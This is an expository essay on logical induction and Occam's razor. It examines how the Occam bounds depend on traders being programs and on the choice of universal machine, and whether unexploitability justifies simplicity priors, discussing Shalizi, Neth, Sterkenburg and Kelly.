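Complexity affects the floor because traders are programs. An example with a weighting that no program can approximate from below shows that the floor depends on this. For each n, let r_n be a string of n bits with κ′(r_n) at least n, where κ′ is complexity for programs that may consult a halting oracle. Such a string exists because fewer than 2^n programs have fewer than n bits. Let H_n be the claim that the first 1 among the unknown bits is at place n and that the n bits after it are r_n. Let H_n have weight 1/(n(n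 + 1)) and every other sentence have weight 0.

These weights sum to 1, but no logical inductor has a floor proportional to them. The ceiling for mutually exclusive hypotheses limits P_∞(H_n) to at most a constant times 2^(−n). For n = 100, the weight is about one in 10,000, while 2^(−100) is about 8 · 10^(−31). The ratio of the weight to 2^(−n) grows without limit with n, so every constant C_w fails for large n. A trader with these budgets could make unlimited gains at limited risk, but no program can work out what it should buy.

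The measure of complexity depends on what the traders can compute. If traders could consult a halting oracle and still none could exploit the prices, the same proof would work for every weighting approximable from below with the oracle, and the strongest floor would be proportional to 2^(−κ′). The criterion therefore does favour a kind of simplicity from the outset, since it tests prices against programs and κ measures the length of programs. Restricting traders to efficient computation does not change κ, because a trader can spread a slow calculation over many days and act on its estimates so far.

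### The weights in the published algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing an algorithm, which contains weights that look much like a simplicity prior. The algorithm lists all efficient traders and combines them into one. The combined trader includes the kth trader once for each whole number b, limiting that copy's losses to b dollars and multiplying its trades by 2^(−k−b).

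The weights keep the total risk finite, because each version of a trader can lose at most b · 2^(−k−b) dollars after weighting, and these amounts add up to $2. The algorithm then chooses prices at which the combined trader can never gain more than $1 in total. If some trader exploited the prices, the combined trader's gains would also be unlimited, because that trader has a small but fixed share in the combination.

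The number k is the trader's place in the list, not the length of its program. If the list runs from short programs to long ones, a 20-bit program may be about the millionth. Its weight is then about 2^(−1,000,000), whereas weighting by program length would give it 2^(−20). The list may be in any order that a program can generate. The proof would work with other positive, computable weights as long as the total risk stays finite.

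The order in which the traders are listed can affect the size of the constant C. Since the combined trader gains at most $1 and the others lose at most $2 in total, the version of the kth trader with loss limit b can gain at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. With b = 2, this is $12,288 for the 10th trader and about $12.6 million for the 20th. Placing the trader used to prove the Occam bounds closer to the front of the list therefore puts a tighter limit on how far prices can fall below 2^(−κ).

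But the form of the bound does not depend on the list or its weights. The proof of the Occam bounds uses only the logical induction criterion, so it applies to every logical inductor, including those produced by a different algorithm.

### Bounds for long rules in learning theory

Cosma Shalizi makes a similar point about learning theory in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). A classification rule sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. According to a well-known result, a rule with a short description that fits the known cases will probably also do well on new ones. Some authors think this explains or even proves Occam's razor. Shalizi accepts the theorem but argues that its proof does not depend on the rule's simplicity.

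In the proof, a rule that errs on at least a fraction q of all cases gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − q)^n. If there are N candidate rules, the chance that at least one such rule gets every example right is at most N · (1 − q)^n. There are at most 2^20, or about a million, self-delimiting programs of 20 bits or fewer, so with n = 1,000 and q = 2%, the chance is below 0.2%.

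Short descriptions matter here only because there are few of them. Shalizi numbers all rules and considers only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no greater than n. For m = 5, this number has 2,185 digits. For n = 1,000, there are only 168 such rules. The chance that one with an error rate of at least 2% fits all the examples is therefore below 3 in ten million, which is a much better guarantee than the one for the million short programs.

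The two settings share a calculation. In learning theory, one can fix weights w(r) for the rules before seeing the data, with a sum of at most 1. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule r that fits all n examples then has an error rate of at most

(ln(1/w(r)) + ln(1/δ))/n.

The weights divide a total allowance δ for misleading coincidences, just as the trader in the Occam proof divides a dollar. In both cases any weights with a finite sum work, but the trader's must also be approximable from below.

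The rules are simple by the measure κ, although Shalizi infers from the enormous numbers that they must be very long and complicated programs. A program can contain m, compute m^(m^m) and look up the rule, which takes about 17 bits plus a constant for m below 1,000. But his conclusion does not depend on this example. Before seeing any data, one could choose 168 rules by tossing a million coins for each. Almost certainly every rule would then have a complexity of about a million bits, and the guarantee would be the same as for the primes.

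The Occam bounds differ from the learning bound because they contain an unknown constant. The learning bound has no such constant, so an arbitrary choice of rules can give a better guarantee than the short programs at a definite sample size. In logical induction, weights that favour 168 sentences chosen by coin tosses also give a floor, but its constant C_w may be tiny, and so may the constant C in the Occam bounds. The theorem alone therefore does not show which floor is higher for finitely many sentences. The advantage of 2^(−κ) appears only over infinitely many sentences, where no other effective weighting can exceed it by an ever larger factor.

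Shalizi has two further objections to the argument from learning theory. The first is that Occam's razor is about truth, but a model known to be wrong may predict better than the correct one, for instance when the correct one has too many quantities to estimate. The second is that the razor is a rule of method, so one would have to explain why choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence is a better way to reach the truth than choosing the one whose statement has the fewest letter "e"s.

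In a later addition, Shalizi recommends a 2020paper by the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, which discusses "Anti-Occam" algorithms, and a 2025 reply by Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis. Shalizi thinks the reply is unfair in calling Herrmann's algorithms ill-defined. He considers them well defined but dependent on how one represents the rules, as are the original Occam algorithms.

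## How much depends on the language in which simplicity is measured?

The complexity κ(φ) depends on the choice of universal machine, and the Occam bounds don't determine which machine to use. Switching machines changes only the constant C in the bounds. But for any finite set of sentences, a different machine can completely reverse their ranking by simplicity.

### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal self-delimiting machines, and let κ_U and κ_V be the complexities they define. The invariance theorem states that there is a number d, which depends on the two machines but not on the sentence, such that

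κ_U(φ) ≤ κ_V(φ) + d for every sentence φ.

Because U is universal, some program of d bits makes it imitate V. Putting this program in front of the shortest program for φ on V gives a program for φ on U, so the shortest program for φ on U is at most d bits longer than the shortest on V. Exchanging the machines gives a similar bound in the other direction, usually with a different number of bits.

Suppose a logical inductor satisfies the Occam bounds with the constant C when U measures complexity. If Γ does not refute φ, then

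P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ_U(φ)) ≥ (C · 2^(−d)) · 2^(−κ_V(φ)).

The lower bound therefore also holds for V, with the constant C · 2^(−d), and the same argument works for the upper bound. The inductor is the same in both cases, since the logical induction criterion is defined without a universal machine. But if d is 100, the constant that this argument guarantees for V is about 10^30 times smaller than C.

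### A machine built around one sentence

Let φ* be the claim that the first million unknown bits are x, where x comes from coin tosses. On an ordinary machine U, its complexity is almost certainly about a million bits. Let V be a machine that first reads a single bit. If it is 1, V prints φ* and stops. If it is 0, V runs U on the rest of the input. V can do everything U can with one extra bit of input, so it is universal too. On V, φ* has complexity 1 and is the simplest sentence in the language, while every other sentence is one bit more complex than on U. The invariance theorem still holds, but a program that makes U imitate V has to contain x, so d is about a million.

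A similar machine can put any finite list of sentences φ_1, …, φ_m in any order of complexity. It prints φ_1 if the input begins with 1, φ_2 if it begins with 01, φ_3 if it begins with 001, and so on. If the input begins with m zeros, it runs U on the rest. Each φ_i then has complexity i, and every other sentence is m bits more complex than before. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) likewise proves that, for priors based on description length, the relative probabilities of any finite set of hypotheses depend entirely on the description language.

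The Occam property leaves C unspecified, so it holds for both U and V even though they rank φ* so differently. Which machine gives the tighter bounds depends on the inductor. The constant for V can be at most 2 · P_∞(φ*), because φ* has complexity 1 on V. If P_∞(φ*) is near 2^(−1,000,000), the constant is tiny. But if P_∞(φ*) is 0.3 and the constant for U is 0.01, the bounds hold for V with the constant 0.02, so V fits this inductor slightly better than U does.

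### Green and grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word to show why the choice of language matters for induction. In one version, an emerald is "grue" if it is green and among the first 1,000 that anyone examines, or blue and not among them. If the first 1,000 are all green, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that the next emerald will be green and the second that it will be blue.

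Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, "green" is basic and the definition of "grue" mentions a number. Suppose instead that a language has the basic words "grue" and "bleen", where a bleen emerald is blue if it is among the first 1,000 and green otherwise. Its speakers would have to define a green emerald as one that is grue if it is among the first 1,000 and bleen otherwise, which is as long as our definition of "grue".

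Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies this to universal machines. Let 0 stand for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one. In an ordinary programming language, a two-line program can print zeros forever, while a program that switches to ones after a certain number of zeros also needs a counter. On a "gruesome" machine, the basic instruction could print zeros in the first 1,000 places and ones after that. The program for endless zeros would then be longer, because it would have to change the later bits to zeros.

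Suppose the green hypothesis is 17 bits simpler than the grue hypothesis on the ordinary machine and 17 bits more complex on the gruesome machine. A prior based on the ordinary machine then favours green by 131,072 to 1, and a prior based on the gruesome machine favours grue by the same odds. The first 1,000 observations do not change these odds. More generally, Muhlstein proves that for any finite data, any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, and any ordering of those hypotheses, some description language ranks the hypotheses by simplicity in that order.

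The 1,001st emerald will refute one of the two hypotheses, but a machine could also give short programs to many similar hypotheses with later switching points. It can do this only to a limited extent. By the earlier count of mistakes, if Solomonoff's M gives the next zero a probability of at most 1/2 at 100 points, the shortest program for endless zeros on that machine has at least 100 bits. Every universal machine has some finite program for endless zeros, so every version of M eventually learns to expect green emeralds.

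### Proposals for a privileged language

Giving all possibilities equal probability does not avoid the problem, because equal probability also depends on how one describes the possibilities. In an example by Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The chance that the next cube has a side below 1 cm is 1/2 if all lengths are equally probable, but 1/8 if all volumes are. Equal probability can also prevent us from learning from what we observe. *Simplicity and indifference* considers 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If every way of colouring the other 900 black or white is equally probable, we learn nothing about them from the ravens we have seen, and the chance that all 900 are black is only about 1 in 10^271.

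*Simplicity and indifference* therefore concludes that either rational priors are relative to a language or there is a privileged language for measuring simplicity. It favours the second view because concluding that all emeralds are grue seems irrational whatever language one speaks. If so, there must be an objective reason to prefer "green", and every theory of induction has to explain what it is. The argument has no force for someone who regards the choice of prior as partly subjective.

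*Simplicity and indifference* tentatively suggests a privileged language based on an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. Its non-logical words would all stand for "perfectly natural" properties, the basic properties that make things objectively similar, of which mass and charge might be examples. One difficulty is that people discovered mass and charge by induction, so a reasoner could not use a list of natural properties to decide how to begin induction.

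Another proposal is to write programs in the native instruction set of an ordinary processor. Defining a short name for a million random bits in a higher-level language then does not shorten the program, because the compiled version still has to contain the bits. But an engineer could build φ* into the circuits of a processor, and the proposal's only reason for excluding that processor is that it is not ordinary.

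Muhlstein argues that description length cannot single out a language, because whichever language we take as the default, programs in any other language need an interpreter and so look longer. The argument doesn't rule out other reasons for preferring a language, such as Lewis's.

It also leaves out an asymmetry. V needs one bit to imitate U, while U needs about a million to imitate V. One could therefore prefer machines that others can imitate with few bits. But every machine takes many bits to imitate on some others, such as a universal machine that does nothing unless its input begins with a billion zeros. One would have to average the number of bits over all machines, and choosing how much weight each machine gets is the same kind of problem as choosing a language.

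### Which probabilities can a logical inductor have?

The Occam bounds alone allow any limits between 0 and 1 for a finite set of independent sentences, because both bounds hold if C is small enough. The logical induction criterion has other consequences that rule out some of these limits. Coherence, for example, prevents φ and "not φ" from both having a limit of 0.9.

A separate theorem shows that coherence is almost the only restriction on the limiting prices of finitely many sentences about unknown bits. It concerns universal inductors, a kind of logical inductor defined in the forum post *universal inductors*. These start from an empty theory, and their prices on each day form a probability distribution over infinite bit strings. If we sort the infinite strings into finitely many classes by looking at finitely many bits, and give the classes positive rational probabilities that sum to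 1, then some universal inductor's prices for the classes converge to exactly those probabilities. It follows that the limits of universal inductors are dense under pointwise convergence. For any distribution over infinite strings, any finite list of sentences about the bits and any margin of error, some universal inductor's limits are within that margin of the distribution's probabilities for every sentence on the list.

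The proof adds one trader to the combined trader in the published algorithm. If a_k is the target for class k, the new trader buys shares in the class when their price is below a_k and sells them when it is above, trading more when the gap is larger. The algorithm does not cap the new trader's losses in advance.

1. Suppose the target probabilities were the true ones. A share in class k would then be worth a_k on average, so the new trader buys below the average value and sells above it. The average value of its holdings never falls.
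2. The algorithm chooses prices at which the combined trader gains at most $1, and the other traders lose at most $2 in total. The new trader can therefore gain at most $3, whichever class the true string belongs to.
3. Since the average is never negative and no class yields more than $3, the new trader's loss in class k is at most 3(1 − a_k)/a_k dollars. For a_k = 1/4, this is $9. Because its losses have a limit, the other traders' gains do too, so the prices still form a logical inductor.
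4. If the price of class k settled at any value other than a_k, the new trader's average profit would grow by at least a fixed amount per day from some day on. It would eventually exceed $3, which step 2 rules out.

For example, we could give a probability of 0.001 to the first 1,001 bits all being 0, 0.899 to the first 1,000 being 0 and the next being 1, and 0.1 to everything else. In the limit, a universal inductor with these targets gives a blue emerald a probability of about 99.9% after 1,000 green ones. It satisfies the Occam bounds like any other logical inductor.

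With a small extension, the proof also covers finite lists of sentences that are independent of a theory such as Peano arithmetic. The new trader only has to wait until the prover has ruled out every combination of truth values that the theory refutes. Some logical inductor over Peano arithmetic therefore gives "Peano arithmetic is consistent" a limiting probability of exactly 0.000001, and another gives it 0.999999.

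This freedom does not extend to infinitely many sentences at once. A comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out that there are only countably many logical inductors, since each is a program, so most distributions are not the limit of any of them. Also, every P_∞ gives probability 0 to any infinite bit string that no program can compute even with a halting oracle. If the probability were positive, the string would have more than half of the probability that P_∞ gives to some finite beginning of it. A program with the oracle could then compute each later bit by finding which value is more probable given the bits before it.

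### Neth's dilemma for Solomonoff induction

The usual reply to language dependence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Because universal machines can simulate one another, any two versions of M dominate each other. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then applies to their normalised forms, in which the probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to 1. If a prior p′ gives positive probability to every event to which p does, then, with probability 1 according to p, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event tends to 0 as both are updated on more of the same data. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, but notes that it gives no reason to expect a green emerald after any particular finite number of green ones.

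Defenders answer the objection that M is uncomputable by saying that one can use computable approximations. For example, one could stop searching for short programs after a fixed time and use the shortest found by then.

Neth argues that the two replies conflict. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and different approximations may exclude different sequences. Neth illustrates this with one prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss and another that gives probability 1 to an endless run of zeros. However many zeros have appeared, the first gives the next zero a probability of 50% and the second gives it 100%. According to a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, if one prior gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability 0, then the first also gives positive probability to the two priors approaching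 maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

If we accepted only approximations that exclude the same events, they would all exclude some computable sequence before any data arrive, even though a universal predictor is supposed to be able to learn every computable pattern. Finding the right universal machine would not be enough either, because two ways of approximating the same prior might still disagree forever.

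Neth considers the objection that a reasoner's real probabilities could be those of M, with the approximations used only to calculate them. He doubts that a physical reasoner can have an uncomputable prior, since it can plausibly represent and act on only a computable one. The argument shows that approximations need not converge, but not that any two reasonable ones would fail to converge. The two priors in the example are much cruder than anyone would use to approximate M.

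### The dilemma applied to logical inductors

Neth's argument concerns computable priors that change only by conditioning on data, whereas a logical inductor revises its prices every day. The limits P_∞ and Q_∞ of two logical inductors both dominate M, and therefore dominate every computable source μ. If the data come from such a source, then by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, with probability 1 each limit comes to agree with μ about all future events, so the two limits also come to agree with each other. This includes the universal inductor that expects a blue emerald after 1,000 green ones. Agreement is harder to establish for data from sources that no program can compute, and *universal inductors* leaves open whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other.

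This guarantee does not extend to prices on finite days. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* describes two logical inductors over Peano arithmetic, P and Q, and a sequence of sentences related to the liar paradox. P's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 1/2. Q comes from the usual algorithm with more powerful traders, which have enough time to work out whether the nth sentence is true, so Q's price for that sentence on day n is close to 0 or 1. The two prices therefore differ by almost 1/2 for every large n, although P's price for each sentence will eventually be right as well.

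The same method produces two universal inductors that disagree about data, although this derivation goes beyond the published proofs. Let P be a universal inductor that uses its prices on day n to predict bit n + 1, and let D be the sequence that Putnam's method builds against these predictions. Let Q be a universal inductor whose traders have enough time to compute D. Since D is computable, Q's limiting probability for the first n bits of D stays above a fixed positive number. Affine Coherence, applied to the more powerful traders, carries this over to Q's prices on day n, so the probability they give to the next bit of D tends to 1. P gives that bit at most 50% on every day n.

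Waiting longer does not solve the problem. If P makes its prediction on day f(n), for any computable f, the same construction gives another sequence and another inductor that disagrees with P on it. P's probability for any particular bit approaches a limit, and the limits of P and Q both come to predict D almost perfectly. But no program can compute in general how long convergence takes, so a reasoner cannot calculate when to stop waiting. In Neth's terms, the daily prices are computable but need not agree, and the limits that converge to the same predictions are uncomputable.

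The question of how a physical reasoner could have an uncomputable prior does not arise for logical inductors. The reasoner's probabilities can be the current day's prices, because the logical induction criterion applies to the daily prices and not to their limit. According to *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, the limit would fail the criterion if a reasoner used it as a fixed set of prices, since some trader could make unlimited gains against it. But both P and Q satisfy the criterion, so it gives no reason to prefer Q's predictions of D to P's.

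## Does the property justify giving simple hypotheses higher prior probability?

The Occam property gives only weak support to the view that simple hypotheses deserve higher prior probability. Anyone who thinks rational probabilities must be unexploitable has to accept a positive lower bound on the probability of every hypothesis that the axioms do not refute. But the case for unexploitability is weakest for the kind of bet that the Occam proof uses. Such a bound is also not evidence that simple hypotheses are true more often than complex ones.

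### The argument from unexploitability

One can turn the Occam property into an argument for an Occamian prior as follows:

1. A rational reasoner with limited computing power does not have probabilities that an efficient trader can exploit.
2. If no efficient trader can exploit a reasoner's probabilities, their limits obey the Occam bounds.
3. A rational reasoner's limiting probability for any unrefuted hypothesis H is therefore at least C · 2^(−κ(H)).
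4. Probabilities with such a floor are an Occamian prior.
5. Rationality therefore requires an Occamian prior.

This argument is a reconstruction. Garrabrant and colleagues prove premise 2 and defend something close to premise 1, but they do not present the bounds as a justification of Occam's razor. They claim that meeting the criterion is one part of reasoning well about logical facts, and they give two reasons. First, the criterion resembles the requirement to avoid Dutch books, which Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 had already proposed to weaken for limited reasoners. Second, it has many desirable consequences. Of 17 properties that earlier authors had asked for, the algorithm is designed to have two, computability and approximate inexploitability, and ten others follow.

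The second reason is of limited use here. The ten properties include non-dogmatism and domination of Solomonoff's M, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider M attractive partly because it gives simpler hypotheses higher prior probability. If such consequences are part of why we trust the criterion, we cannot use the criterion to justify them. The argument has to rest on the comparison with Dutch books, or on consequences unrelated to simplicity.

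Premise 1 is limited to efficient traders because no computable reasoner could avoid exploitation by all computable ones. Let φ_n be the sentence "the reasoner's price for φ_n on day n is below 50 cents". A trader with enough time can calculate that price in advance. If it is below 50 cents, φ_n is true and the trader buys a share. Otherwise φ_n is false and the trader sells one. Either way, the trader gains at least 50 cents when the prover settles φ_n, and it can then repeat the trade on a later sentence of the same form.

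Some limit on the traders is therefore necessary, and polynomial time is a convenient choice. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method would work just as well with traders limited to linear time. The exact limit matters little for the Occam bounds.

### How exploitation differs from a Dutch book

Suppose a reasoner prices both φ and "not φ" at 60 cents, and a bookmaker sells it one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the shares pays $1, so the reasoner loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers often treat this sure loss as a sign of inconsistency, because the reasoner values the same thing at $1.20 under one description and at $1 under another.

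Exploitation covers this kind of mistake and others that are less like it.

| Mistake in the prices | Plausible worlds in which the trader's gains grow without limit | Does anyone pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem costs 50 cents forever | all, once the prover lists it | yes, $1 a share |
| Γ proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone, and one share of each costs 50 cents in total | all, once the prover lists "φ or ψ" | no |
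| The price of an independent sentence φ falls to 0 | only those in which φ is true | no |

The proofs of non-dogmatism and of the Occam bounds use the kind of bet in the last row. If φ is false, the trader loses its dollar to the reasoner. A limiting probability of 0 for an independent sentence is also consistent with the laws of probability, so no classical Dutch book exists against it.

A stronger requirement, called strict coherence, forbids any set of bets on which the reasoner might lose and cannot win. It excludes a price of exactly 0, at which the reasoner would give away shares of φ. But it sets no minimum above 0, since even a reasoner who sells a share for one trillionth of a dollar could win that amount.

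The Occam bounds do set such a minimum, and the bets behind it are even less like a Dutch book. The following example goes beyond the published proofs. Suppose every hypothesis H in an infinite list of mutually exclusive hypotheses has a limiting price of 2^(−2κ(H)), which is positive but too low for the bounds. A trader spends 2^(−κ(H)) dollars on each hypothesis and receives 2^(κ(H)) shares. For a hypothesis of 40 bits, it pays about a trillionth of a dollar for about 1.1 trillion shares. The possible gains have no upper limit across the list, so the trader exploits the prices. But at most one hypothesis is true in any world, so the trader's gains in any single world are finite. If the 40-bit hypothesis is true, it makes about $1.1 trillion.

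These trades are fair by the reasoner's own probabilities. It assigns probability 2^(−80) to owing $2^40, so its expected loss is $2^(−40), exactly the amount it received. Anyone who objects to the trade must claim that the world in which H is true deserves more weight than the reasoner gives it, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

A defender can reply that the criterion cannot rely on the reasoner's probabilities because those are what it evaluates. The criterion counts every world that the prover has not excluded, since a limited reasoner cannot tell which of those worlds are impossible. This is a good reason to count a world that the prover may later exclude or confirm, but it is a weaker reason for independent sentences, which the prover will never prove or disprove.

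The argument also relies on Garrabrant and colleagues' idealised bookmaker, who must buy and sell at the listed prices. A real bookmaker could refuse any bet that might leave them owing more than $1,000 on unsettled sentences. They would still lose 50 cents a day to a trader who buys an underpriced theorem after it has been proved, but their losses on independent sentences could not exceed $1,000.

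### Bets that settle

Bets on observations do settle, and a logical inductor can make them. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some of the basic sentences could stand for the bits of a webcam image and others for mathematical statements, so that one inductor would learn about both. The camera would then do for the image what the prover does for mathematics. A share in "the next bit is 0" would pay $1 or become worthless as soon as the bit arrives. (Their definition assumes that a program generates the list of settled sentences, which may not be true of a camera, and they leave the idea for later work.)

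The reasoner can lose money on these bets. If the camera sends only zeros and the price of the next zero stays at 50 cents, a trader who buys one share each time gains 50 cents per bit.

But the Occam bounds add information only about sentences that remain independent forever, and the camera eventually settles every claim about the first thousand bits. This is a problem for the defender of premise 1, because the floor matters only for sentences on which nobody pays.

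Bets that settle do support a different requirement, that the reasoner should eventually learn any pattern an efficient trader could profit from. This requirement has no special connection with simplicity. Suppose the camera's output repeats the same block of a million coin tosses forever. The pattern takes about a million bits to describe, but a trader whose program contains the block can predict every bit, so the reasoner must eventually learn the pattern too.

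Simplicity can affect how much the reasoner loses in the meantime. Suppose that it prices each next bit by a predictor P, and that a bettor starts with one dollar. Each time, the bettor divides all its money between shares in 0 and shares in 1, in proportion to the probabilities that another predictor ν gives them. After the string x, it has

ν(x)/P(x) dollars.

If P(x) is always at least w · ν(x), the bettor can never have more than 1/w dollars. For a predictor that dominates M, this limit is a constant times 2^(K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Ignoring the constant, the limit is about $1 million for a bettor with a 20-bit program and about $1.1 trillion for one with a 40-bit program.

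No reasoner can set a low limit on every bettor's wealth. Suppose a hundred bettors start with $1 each, and each predicts a different infinite sequence with certainty. P's probabilities for long enough beginnings of those sequences add up to at most 1, so at least one beginning has a probability of 1% or less. If it occurs, the bettor who predicted it has at least $100. A reasoner must therefore choose which bettors to limit most tightly. Choosing those with short programs makes sense if their predictions are the likeliest to come true, but that reasoning again assumes what the argument is meant to establish.

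### Sterkenburg's argument about Solomonoff prediction

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, shows why a similar argument for Occam's razor, based on Solomonoff's predictor, fails. The argument's first premise is that Solomonoff predictors, one for each universal machine, favour whichever next bit makes the data more compressible. The second is that they are reliable "in essentially every case", meaning that their predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities if the source of the data is effective (Sterkenburg's term for approximable from below). It seems to follow that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

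Sterkenburg rewrites both premises in Bayesian terms:

1. A Bayesian predictor is a weighted average of hypotheses. Its prior weights express an inductive assumption, because a hypothesis of weight 0 is a pattern that the predictor will never extend into the future.
2. Every predictor of this kind is reliable if its assumption is correct. If the true source S has weight W(S), the predictor's expected total penalty exceeds that of someone who knows the source by at most log₂(1/W(S)) bits.
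3. By a theorem of Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, the Solomonoff predictors are exactly the Bayesian predictors that give every effective source a positive weight, using weights that are themselves effective.
4. The original argument therefore amounts to this: predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective.

The result in step 2 does not depend on simplicity. Suppose a predictor gives a weight of 1/3 to each of three coins, which land heads 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. If one of these coins is the true source, the predictor's extra penalty is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, over an infinite series of tosses.

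Step 3 implies that some Solomonoff predictors assign very strange prior weights. For example, a predictor can give weight 1/4 to a sequence that repeats one block of a million coin tosses, and divide the remaining 3/4 among all effective sources by some effective rule. This is a Solomonoff predictor for some universal machine. Its extra penalty is at most 2 bits if the repeating sequence occurs, but may be ten times as large for a sequence of zeros.

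Sterkenburg considers whether effectiveness could itself be a kind of simplicity. Any assumption narrows the possibilities, so in a weak sense any assumption could count as a simplicity preference. We would need a separate argument that effectiveness counts as one more than other assumptions do. Even then, the reliability would come from step 2, which holds for every countable list of hypotheses.

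### Does the argument carry over to logical inductors?

The Occam bounds are equivalent to the general theorem that every effective weighting of sentences gives a lower bound on their probabilities, including weightings that favour long sentences. One can therefore state the Occam bounds in full without mentioning program length.

This restatement plays the same role as the theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. It shows that the apparent preference for short descriptions follows from the fact that the traders are programs. Premise 4 of the argument from unexploitability then looks arbitrary, because every logical inductor also has a floor that favours long sentences. If a floor proportional to 2^(−κ) is enough to make a prior Occamian, this other floor should be enough to make it anti-Occamian.

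The part about circularity carries over less directly. The argument about Solomonoff prediction assumes that the source of the data is effective. Sterkenburg sees little reason to turn a notion about what we can calculate into a constraint on the world, and finds it more natural to treat effectiveness as a limit on our own methods. If every prediction method we could design is effective, then Solomonoff's predictor will eventually predict as well as any of them. This would be a pragmatic defence in the tradition of Hans Reichenbach, who argued that induction is worth using because it will work if any method does.

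The logical induction criterion uses computability in this second way. It limits the traders and assumes nothing about the world, so the Occam bounds hold however the unknown bits turn out. Domination likewise implies that, on any sequence, P_∞'s total penalty exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits. Someone could defend P_∞ on these grounds without claiming that the world is simple or even computable. But this defence only shows that P_∞ does well compared with other predictors, and nobody can use P_∞ in practice because no program can compute it.

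### Are simple hypotheses more often true?

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer whose reading never changes, since it points to the simple theory however complex the truth is. Such a preference gives no information about whether the truth is simple. The Occam floors have the same defect, because C · 2^(−κ(H)) is the same whether H is true or false, and it would not change if complex hypotheses were true far more often than simple ones.

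Convergence theorems connect probabilities with the truth only under an assumption, which for the bound on P_∞'s total error is that the source is computable. P_∞ satisfies the Occam bounds, yet with a halting oracle one can apply Putnam's method to it and build a sequence in which it gives every bit a probability of at most 51%.

Even where the source is computable, convergence is not a reason to favour simplicity in particular. Kelly points out that almost any other prior bias would also stop affecting predictions as data accumulate. He compares concluding that a bias helps us find the truth to saying that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it. The universal inductor that predicts a blue emerald after 1,000 green ones also converges to the truth on a computable source.

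Leuenberger (2025), in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor*, claims a proof that avoids such doubts. In this argument, every program that explains the past observations gets one vote on what comes next. Almost all of the voters are very complex, because long programs far outnumber short ones, but Leuenberger argues that the winning prediction will still agree with that of the simplest programs. The earlier example of padding shows why this might be so, since a 10-bit program has about a million 30-bit extensions that all make the same predictions.

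The result depends on the choice of programming language. Leuenberger recommends the untyped lambda calculus, a minimal language with a single kind of computational step, and argues that we can recognise it as simple by common sense, before defining complexity. If we grant this, the proof establishes how the votes are split, but not that the majority is usually right. That would require the true program to be something like a random choice among the voters, and giving every program an equal chance is itself a prior. Leuenberger acknowledges that no proof of this kind has been widely accepted and cites Sterkenburg's work as evidence.

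### Fewest changes of mind

Kelly defends Occam's razor without assuming that the truth is probably simple, arguing instead that a preference for simplicity minimises the number of times we have to change our minds before we reach the truth.

The blog post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* explains the idea with a game. There are finitely many kinds of particle. In each round, either a new kind appears or nothing does, and a scientist states how many kinds there are. The scientist must eventually settle on the right number. The Occam strategy is to state the number seen so far, which leads to exactly one change of mind for each kind.

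Suppose a hasty scientist follows this strategy up to 11 particles and then jumps to 12 without having seen another. No new particle may appear for a long time. If the scientist never returns to 11, they will be wrong forever if there are only 11. If they do return, the twelfth could then appear.

| Event | Occam strategy | Changes so far | Hasty scientist | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
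| 11 particles seen | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Nature stays silent | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| The silence continues | 11 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| A twelfth particle appears | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 |

If the twelfth particle had appeared soon after the jump, the hasty scientist would have been right earlier and with no extra change of mind. The Occam strategy's advantage is therefore in the worst case, and it does not show that 11 is more probable than 12.

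In this game, one theory is simpler than another if the first cannot imitate the second. A world with 256 particles can look like one with 254 while the last two stay hidden, but a world with 254 can never produce a 255th. This order often differs from the one given by prefix complexity. The number 256 is 2^8 and has a short description in many languages, so its floor may well be higher than that of 254. Someone who has seen 254 particles should still say 254 if they want to minimise changes of mind.

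Logical inductors do not always follow the efficient strategy either. Suppose a 1 means that a new particle is observed and a 0 means that none is, and a universal inductor initially gives a probability of 0.899 to a run of 1,000 zeros followed by a 1. In the limit, the inductor starts by favouring the hypothesis that there is at least one particle. After enough zeros it will switch to the hypothesis that there are none, and if a particle then appears it will have to switch back. The Occam strategy would have needed only one change, so unexploitability does not imply efficiency in Kelly's sense.

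One commenter on the post thought the rules, together with the assumption of a hostile Nature, seemed designed to make this strategy the best. The commenter also described a device that has emitted a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. Most people would expect another in ten seconds, but Kelly holds that Occam's razor gives no guidance on the question. The post's author thinks one could get the intuitive answer by treating "a particle always comes every ten seconds" as one of the possible theories. But if redescribing the game can change which theory is simplest, the problem of grue returns. Commenters also could not see how to get a Bayesian prior from the theorem.

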